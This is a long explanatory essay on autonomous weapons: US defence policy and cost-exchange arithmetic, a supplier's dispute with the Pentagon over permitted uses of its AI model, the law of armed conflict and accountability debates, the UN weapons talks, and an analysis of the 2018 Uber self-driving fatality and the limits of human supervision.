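Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been pressing officials to approve weapons faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 5 November keeps legal reviews but tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The rule is reasonable because an official who blocks a defence that would have saved a base should have to explain the decision. But if the department records only the risks of refusing, an official who doubts whether a weapon is safe will find it easier to approve it than to refuse.

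Some projects already depart from the Pentagon's advice on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after its release. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that only three of ten authorised posts in the office that teaches those principles were filled in February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The answers still matter because they came from people building the systems, who had little to gain by reporting faults.

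### The cost exchange

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 30 November, under which the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, although the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission is to supply cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers "while winning the cost exchange".

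The *cost exchange* compares what a defender spends to destroy a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. Suppose an interceptor missile costs $4 million and an attack drone costs $35,000. These are assumed round numbers, close to the prices commonly quoted for a modern Patriot missile and an Iranian-designed Shahed drone. If the defender fires one missile at each drone, the ratio is:

4,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 114

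A defender who fires a $4 million missile at a $35,000 drone spends $114 for every dollar the attacker spends. Firing the missile can still be sensible if the drone would otherwise destroy a $100 million radar, but the attacker can afford to keep going much longer. The Senate's 2027 defence spending bill includes $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. If all of it went on $4 million missiles, it would buy 8,000, while 8,000 drones would cost the attacker only $280 million. The defender is also limited by its stocks of munitions, which American operations in 2026 showed to be thin, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

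A defender could reverse the cost ratio with small interceptor drones. Assuming each interceptor costs $5,000 and the defender uses one per attacking drone, the defender spends about 14 cents for every dollar the attacker spends. At that price, paying the people who fly the interceptors can become the largest expense.

The same Senate bill provides $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, or roughly $100,000 for each of about two million active and reserve personnel. A base that wants to be able to fly 1,000 interceptors at once, at any hour, with one operator for each, needs about 4,000 operators, because it takes about four people to keep one seat filled around the clock. Those operators would cost about $400 million a year. The table assumes one attack a year by 1,000 drones, which cost the attacker $35 million.

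| Interceptors per operator | Operators employed | Operators' yearly cost | Interceptors used | Defender's total | Defender's spending per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | $400 million | $5 million | $405 million | $11.57 |
| 10 | 400 | $40 million | $5 million | $45 million | $1.29 |
| 50 | 80 | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million | $0.37 |

A defender who needs one operator for every interceptor loses the exchange badly, even though the interceptor is much cheaper than its target. The defender wins if one operator handles fifty interceptors, but in a mass attack that operator has only seconds for each interceptor.

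Most of the cost comes from operators waiting for an attack. If the same attack came every month, one-to-one control would cost $460 million a year, close to the attacker's $420 million. An operator who flew ten interceptors a day for 200 days a year would add only $50 to the price of each interceptor. The military could connect several bases to one pool of operators, since the bases are unlikely to all be attacked in the same hour. The cost of human control therefore depends heavily on how the military organises its operators, and a commander told to spend less than the attacker should try reorganising them before buying more autonomy.

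The ratio also leaves out mistakes. Raising the number of interceptors per operator from ten to fifty saves $32 million a year in this example. Mistakenly shooting down one friendly helicopter could cost as much, in addition to any deaths among its crew.

### What a supplier gains from autonomy

The table also shows why a company would want to sell autonomy. Software that lets one person run fifty interceptors instead of one saves the buyer $392 million a year. A company could charge $100 million a year for it and the buyer would still save $292 million, while copying the software onto another thousand drones would cost the company very little. A manufacturer that sells only the drone competes to sell a $5,000 machine. Because the saving grows with every operator removed, the software company has a reason to advertise how few people its product needs and little reason to recommend hiring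 more.

New companies have a particular interest in autonomous weapons because established manufacturers dominate the rest of the market. A start-up that cannot match an established company's factories may be able to offer better software. The Senate spending bill includes $40.6 billion for long-term contracts for nine existing munitions, including Patriot and Tomahawk missiles, and $1.9 billion for "new entrant" munitions, most of which are meant to be cheap. Not all of the new weapons choose their own targets.

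Suppliers also benefit from vague definitions. If the Pentagon agrees that an operator has selected a "specific target group", the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and avoids two senior reviews, which could let a young company earn revenue months sooner. Scale AI, which sells AI services, promotes "agentic warfare", in which software would plan and carry out actions in several steps. Tan finds it unclear where such software would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

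A company with a commercial interest can still make a good product. If it expects repeat orders, it wants its drones to work, and soldiers will complain if the drones fail. But the customer is the military, and families living near a target have no part in the sale.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

At least one supplier has tried to limit what the military could do with its product. The Arms Control Association reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

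Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. It left open that later models might be reliable enough. The Pentagon held that an elected government decides which lawful operations to carry out and that a contractor should not have a veto. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, so "any lawful use" could include the use that Anthropic had ruled out.

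The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon in late February. Under the terms OpenAI published, the military may not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction may exclude very little, because the directive requires human judgment but not control over each attack. The restriction also depends partly on department policy, which the Pentagon can change.

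The dispute was still going on in June, when NSPM-11 turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

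The Pentagon has a strong case against letting suppliers switch off systems already in use. If a company disabled a base's missile defence during an attack because it disapproved of the war, people on the base could die, and the company would know far less than the commander about what was happening. Refusing to sell for a particular purpose is different, because the military learns of the refusal before anyone depends on the product and can look for another supplier. The risk is that every supplier accepts the Pentagon's terms, leaving nobody outside the government able to object to an unreliable weapon before soldiers receive it.

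### If the rival does it first

Advocates of faster autonomy often justify it by pointing at other countries. NSPM-11 describes competitors deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* mentions military leaders who think the United States may have to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Their reasoning has four premises:

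1. A rival will field weapons that attack without waiting for a person.
2. Those weapons will defeat weapons that wait.
3. Losing to them would be worse than the mistakes that come from removing the person.
4. Nothing else, such as better defences, more operators or a treaty, would prevent the loss.

If all four are true, a state has to remove the human whether or not it wants to.

The war in Ukraine considerably supports the first premise, since both sides have apparently tried such weapons. Whether the second premise holds depends on the task. A missile defence that waits for human approval can easily act too late, but a slow attack drone gains little from saving ten seconds. Autonomy helps such a drone more by making it resistant to jamming, though a fibre-optic cable to the operator can sometimes do the same.

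Hegseth asserted something close to the third premise in a January speech quoted by NPR, when he said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. That could be true of a weapon that shoots down missiles but not of one that hunts soldiers in a town, so the claim has to be argued separately for each weapon.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a state can need to shoot down a swarm of autonomous drones without needing its own attack drones to choose targets unsupervised. The directive already exempts human-supervised defences against objects such as drones from senior review. Every rival can also make the same argument. If two states both remove their operators, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to correct mistakes.

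Such mistakes become more dangerous when both sides have fast systems. Suppose warships of two hostile navies meet 20 times a day in a strait, and each ship's automatic weapons wrongly conclude that they are under attack once in 100,000 meetings. Over a year that gives 14,600 chances of an error, since there are two ships at every meeting:

20 × 365 × 2 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.15

The chance of at least one wrongful shot in the year is about 14%. If one ship fires wrongly, the other ship's system detects a real attack and, if it is set to retaliate automatically, fires back without any malfunction. Both crews could learn of the battle only after several people had died, and neither government would have decided to start it.

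A state can avoid most of this danger and still act fast where it needs to. A ship has to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, but it can usually wait a few minutes before attacking the ship that launched it. The state could automate the interception and leave the counter-attack to a person, who might use those minutes to call the other side. Waiting is harder if the ship expects a second salvo, but it can keep intercepting missiles while the person decides.

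People have sometimes used such a delay well. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real surprise attack would probably have involved far more than five, a consideration the software did not include. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Extra minutes do not always help, as the Vincennes case showed.

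### Why soldiers want a say

Soldiers have reasons besides concern for civilians to want human judgment. They are often the people closest to the weapon when something goes wrong, as in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns. A commander who cannot predict where a weapon will attack also cannot safely send troops into the same area, so an army can lose some of the speed the weapon was meant to provide.

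Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added the provision on ultimate human responsibility to the Senate bill, then voted against the bill because of its cost and the administration's lack of openness about the war in Iran. Gallego (2026), a senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 to warn that a rapid rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

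## The United Nations talks and the question of who answers for a machine's attack

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the American armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, whereas everyone who fights a war is bound by the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Most of that law's rules are based on the assumption that a person decides what to attack, so lawyers have to work out how they apply when nobody sees the target before the machine strikes.

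Suppose a commander launches a drone to search 25 square kilometres behind enemy lines for half an hour. The drone has a list of military vehicles to attack and no radio link. It explodes on impact, and the commander will not learn what it hit unless someone goes to look.

### Three duties of an attacker

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps victims of war, focuses on three duties in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

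*Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An attacker must spare soldiers who are surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and this can depend on motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is personal gain but not if it is to help the enemy, although the theft would look the same on camera in both cases.

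An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops qualifies only while the army is using it.

*Proportionality* means not launching an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, including indirect harm such as a hospital losing its power supply. Hitting an army truck beside a block of flats is likely to harm more civilians than hitting it in a forest, and the commander in the example does not know which the drone will do.

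*Precaution* means doing everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians. This includes choosing a suitable weapon, giving a warning when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The commander can study the area before launch but cannot call the drone back. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. If a drone controlled through an optical fibre could reach the same trucks, the law might therefore require the commander to use it.

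Lawyers disagree about when an autonomous attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, the commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike the drone might make in those 25 square kilometres and 30 minutes would be lawful. This is very demanding, but it would be worse to say that the attack begins only when the drone picks out a truck, because the duty to check the target would then arise when nobody could carry it out.

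### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns as it operates may develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so nobody can fairly be blamed for it.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. The programmers could not foresee what the machine would do, and may have warned the army of this. The commander ordered the launch but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody would be responsible, and that using such a weapon would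 therefore be wrong.

The claim about programmers is too strong for the drone in the example. Its developers cannot predict that it will mistake one particular farmer's lorry for an army truck, but they can test the software on thousands of pictures and measure how often it makes that kind of mistake. If they find that it happens one time in ten and keep quiet, they are to blame for some of the deaths that follow. Matthias's argument works better for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because its software will have changed since it was tested. Nothing published suggests that the drones near Bakhmut or in Zaporizhzhia kept learning after launch.

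The commander chose the area, the time, the target list and a weapon that nobody could recall, though not the truck itself. If refugees were using a road through the area and the commander never checked, the commander was clearly at fault. Fault is harder to assign if the commander watched the area for a week and saw only army vehicles, but a family drove in ten minutes after the launch. In that case the commander may have done nothing wrong. But if the same family had driven into an artillery barrage, people would call it a terrible accident without concluding that artillery creates a responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument was also about machines much more able to decide for themselves than a drone that compares pictures with a list.

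The text under discussion at the United Nations states that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in *Box V* (2026). Governments are not proposing to punish machines, which Sparrow rightly says would achieve nothing.

A more practical problem is evidence. If the drone kills the family, the cause may be a commander who skipped the checks, software that misread the vehicle, false navigation signals from the enemy that drew the drone out of its area, or bad luck. Different people would be to blame in each case, and perhaps nobody if it was bad luck. Without video or a surviving computer, a court may be unable to tell which of these happened.

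Criminal law leaves a further gap. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent connected to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted. A careless commander, like a careless gunner, could break the duty of precaution without committing a war crime, but a weapon without a communications link makes it easier for the person who launched it not to know what happened.

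### Three replies, tried on the same drone

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, replied to critics that whoever decides to use an autonomous weapon is responsible for that decision, as with any other weapon. This rightly makes the commander in the example responsible for launching over a road full of refugees. It also gives commanders a reason to refuse weapons they don't understand.

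Schmitt's reply works less well if the manufacturer exaggerated its test results. The commander would then answer for a defect that nobody outside the company could have found. Boeing similarly blamed the pilots at first for the 737 Max crashes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable too, and objects that the text the experts sent to the conference gives those companies no responsibility.

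In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the law of armed conflict without anyone intending it, and that the state using the weapon should be financially liable even if no individual committed a crime. Victims' relatives would not have to prove what the commander was thinking, but they would still have to show which state used the weapon and that the strike was a serious violation. A state that expected to pay for such violations would also have a reason to buy more reliable weapons and keep better records.

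Victims would have difficulty getting the money, because states rarely let foreign victims sue them over a war, and a government that denies launching the drone is unlikely to pay voluntarily. Compensation also doesn't include a declaration that a particular person committed a serious wrong, as a criminal conviction does. But Crootof's proposal would still allow people at fault to be prosecuted, and it would help where prosecution is impossible.

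The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who sees a vehicle approaching may shoot early for fear of dying. A drone has no life to protect, so its designers could program it to wait for better evidence and call off the attack if none appears. The Russian pilots near Kherson deliberately attacked civilians they could see, which shows that unlawful killing may result from a human's decision even when that human has a clear view of the target.

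A drone that gives up whenever it is unsure would also end many flights without destroying anything, so an army trying to destroy as many vehicles as possible may let it attack when it is less certain. Better rules for holding fire also cannot supply missing information, and the drone in the example has only its own sensors. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably distinguish a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender from one who is about to raise it and fire. Arkin's claim is about what engineers could build, and testing it would require comparing such a machine with soldiers on the same task. Even if the machine did better, somebody would still have to find out why it killed the people it killed.

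### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase is meant to exclude control in name only, such as that of a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it might attack. Meaningful control need not require a person to approve every shot. A Phalanx crew that knows which aircraft are nearby, understands the system's settings and can switch it off arguably has more control than an analyst who approves a name after 20 seconds.

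The United Nations talks have used a different term, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. "Context-appropriate" allows for the difference between a missile over open sea and a lorry in a town, but it also lets governments decide that a context calls for very little control. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not mention control.

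Before launching the drone in the example, the commander can limit the area, the time and the types of target, and can test the drone against similar vehicles. A government that considers these measures enough control could approve the drone, but one that requires the ability to intervene during the attack could not.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC's proposal replaces the general phrase with specific limits. It would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. It would restrict all the others in several ways:

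- they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars;
- users would have to limit how long the weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many strikes it makes;
- users could activate it only where civilians and civilian objects are absent;
- a person would have to supervise it and be able to intervene in time, or, where that is impossible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

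Applied to weapons described earlier, the proposal would have roughly these results:

| Weapon and use | Result under the proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at a missile over open sea | Allowed | The target is a military object and a crew supervises |
| Harpy searching for enemy radars | Allowed within limits | It would need bounds on time and area, no civilians present, and a way to stop or disable it |
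| Quadcopters searching for soldiers | Banned | They target people |
| Drone searching for civilian lorries that an army has borrowed | Not allowed | The lorries are military only while the army uses them |
| Drone locking onto a truck its pilot has marked | Outside the proposal | A person selected the target |

The ICRC's rules could allow the drone in the example if its list contained only tanks and similar vehicles, the area was free of civilians, and the drone disabled itself at the end of the half hour. The rules would therefore not require a radio link in every case.

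The limit on place does much of the work, because the same software makes more harmful mistakes where there are more civilians. Suppose the software recognises 95% of army vehicles and wrongly matches 5% of civilian ones. In an area with 10 army vehicles and 10 civilian ones, it would produce on average 9.5 correct matches and 0.5 wrong ones, so 5% of its matches would be civilian. If there were 90 civilian vehicles, the share would be:

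4.5 ÷ (9.5 + 4.5) ≈ 32%

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Engineers usually cannot explain why an image-recognition program classified one picture as a tank, but they can measure how often it is right. If "explained" in the ban means giving the reason for each match, the ban could cover nearly every drone that selects targets with machine vision. If test results are enough, it might cover only some complicated swarms and weapons that keep learning in the field. Negotiators would have to choose between these readings, because buyers need to know which drones are legal.

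The ICRC would ban targeting people because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, while a tank will probably still be a military objective half an hour after a drone is launched. Critics could also object that the ban is inconsistent, since a drone that destroys a tank normally kills the crew, who could surrender too. But an attacker can more safely predict the status of a tank than that of a person on foot.

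The ICRC based its case for banning autonomous weapons that target people partly on existing practice, because armed forces had mostly used autonomous weapons against objects. It first published this argument in October 2025, before the Bakhmut test became public. That test suggests the practice may already be changing, which makes a ban more urgent and harder to obtain. In the ICRC's account, the most successful weapons bans came before armies used the weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. With anti-personnel mines, governments spent years on restrictions before most agreed to a ban in 1997. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, renewed the call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

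### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law already covers these weapons. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever the technology, and the ICRC itself thinks existing law prohibits some autonomous weapons. If a drone cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier, using it where there are buses is already illegal. A detailed treaty might also become outdated, or ban a future drone that would harm fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use.

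The ICRC replies that governments disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons. One army's lawyers may approve a drone that another's would reject, and with a specific rule, both would know in advance whether it was legal. This is a good reason for a treaty with definite limits, such as a ban on targeting people, but a treaty that only repeated the three duties would add little.

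Verification is a more serious problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could show them a piloted drone and install target-selection software after they leave. Countries that obeyed the treaty might then face enemies that had secretly prepared to break it.

Governments have accepted weapons treaties without strict inspection before. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on governments' own reports and outside monitoring. Investigators can examine captured drones, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, and a treaty could require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. These methods would mostly expose violations after an attack, and only if the evidence survived. They would do more to discourage routine use by armies that care about their reputation than to prevent a secret stockpile.

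Military need is the strongest objection to a ban on autonomous weapons for a country under invasion. An army whose radio links keep failing may lose soldiers and territory if it cannot use drones that find their own targets, and the invader may ignore the ban anyway. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure.

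How much an army would give up under a ban depends on the terms. The ICRC's proposal would allow missile defences, and autonomous drones that hunt tanks in areas without civilians. It would ban drones that hunt infantry and most autonomous attacks in towns. That could be a real loss for Ukraine, though pilots using optical fibre or lock-on could still carry out many of the same attacks. Supporters of a ban have to argue that the loss is worth bearing because the ban would protect people, including the army's own soldiers when the enemy has such drones too.

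### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Countries adopted this treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed properly. It now has 128 parties and five *protocols*, each with rules for one kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

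In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations meeting report (2025). The word "instrument" is deliberately broad and can mean a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration. The group, chaired by a Dutch diplomat, spent three years on a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Magnus Løvold, who reports on the talks and favours binding rules, writes that the United States and Russia had considerably weakened it before it was adopted.

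The next step was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to write a new protocol, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Peru was already calling for a ban in the 2010s. France and Germany had supported a two-part approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulate the rest. Britain had resisted a new treaty, arguing that existing law was enough.

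Jurist, a legal news service, reported that at the conference the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty, so some of those states might not sign one.

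Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the week:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
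| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to write it and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

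The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the decision a significant step forward. It is a step forward in that the experts' task is now to write an instrument and no longer just its "elements", but it commits no government to a treaty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The consensus rule favors states that would be content with no agreement. If Russia blocked a deal by refusing the word "negotiate", nothing would change for it, but supporters of a treaty would lose the only process in which the major military powers were taking part. The supporters therefore had good reason to keep making concessions. The same will be true in 2028, when a single party will again be able to block a binding protocol. The one advantage of consensus is that the countries with the most advanced weapons are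 more likely to follow rules they have accepted.

Supporters of a treaty could go around the veto through the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for another, with the United States joining Russia in opposition. These resolutions are not binding and did not start negotiations, but a later one could start them.

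The General Assembly has previously adopted a weapons treaty that a few states had blocked. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by a large majority. The treaty came into force in 2014, but Russia never signed it and the United States never ratified it.

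## Two crashes: Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Courts and regulators have more power over a crash on a public road than over a strike in a war, because they can demand the machine's data and punish whoever was at fault. On 18 March 2018 a car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator sat behind the wheel looking down. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car threw a woman into the path of an empty driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and dragged her about 6 metres.

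### 5.6 seconds on Mill Avenue

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash mainly from the car's data. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radars, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. Just before ten at night, the car was travelling at about 44 mph, slightly under the speed limit, as Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

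| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
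| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification. Suppose an object is 8 metres to the left of the car's lane, and 6.6 metres away a second later. Software that compares the two positions can calculate that the object is approaching the lane at walking pace. If it discards the first position, it has to predict the direction from the type of object, and a bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along the lane.

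Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross the road outside crosswalks, although it trained its human operators to watch for them and the operators routinely encountered them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

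### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then delayed its response for one second, as Uber had designed it to, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not signal to the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely; otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

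Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. These were a safety risk as well as uncomfortable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But the risk of false alarms is a poor reason not to brake hard when a crash is certain, since a slower impact is less likely to kill.

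The delay was also only part of the problem. Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second, which keeps a ride smooth. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum:

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 s

The car had 1.2 seconds and about 22 metres left. The second and third rows of this table are rough calculations from those figures.

| Response | Speed at impact |
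|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, with Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up | About 35 mph |
| No delay, with the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash | About 24 mph |
| Volvo's factory emergency brake, in Volvo's simulations | No collision in 17 of 20 runs, under 10 mph in the other three |

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The factory brake did much better in the simulations partly because it started slightly earlier, and slowing the car gave Herzberg time to walk out of its way. Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

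Uber had arranged for the factory brake to switch off whenever its own software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's braking unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Switching the brake off let Uber test before solving these technical problems. Uber and Volvo had solved both by the time Uber resumed testing nine months later.

### One operator instead of two

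Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it use more test vehicles. The change also halved the staff needed in the car for each hour of testing, whether or not that was the purpose. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, put two people in each car.

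The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had placed a personal phone low in the centre console. Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Vasquez then looked up and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

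Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet. But the tablet's log recorded no activity at the time, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been checking work messages on another phone.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg as the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The operator had working brakes and enough time to react, but was not watching.

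### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

People who supervise an automated system often take over badly when it fails, because they have stopped following what it is doing or lost practice at doing the job themselves. Psychologists call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Lisanne Bainbridge described its causes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the machine and handle whatever the designers could not automate. Bainbridge cited experiments suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Vasquez had been on public roads for longer than that, 39 minutes, when Herzberg stepped into the road.

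Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers faced navigation decisions on a simulated car journey. Some decided for themselves, some received recommendations from a computer, some had to approve the computer's choice, some could veto it, and some left the decision entirely to the computer. The researchers then made the computer fail and measured how long the volunteers took to decide without it.

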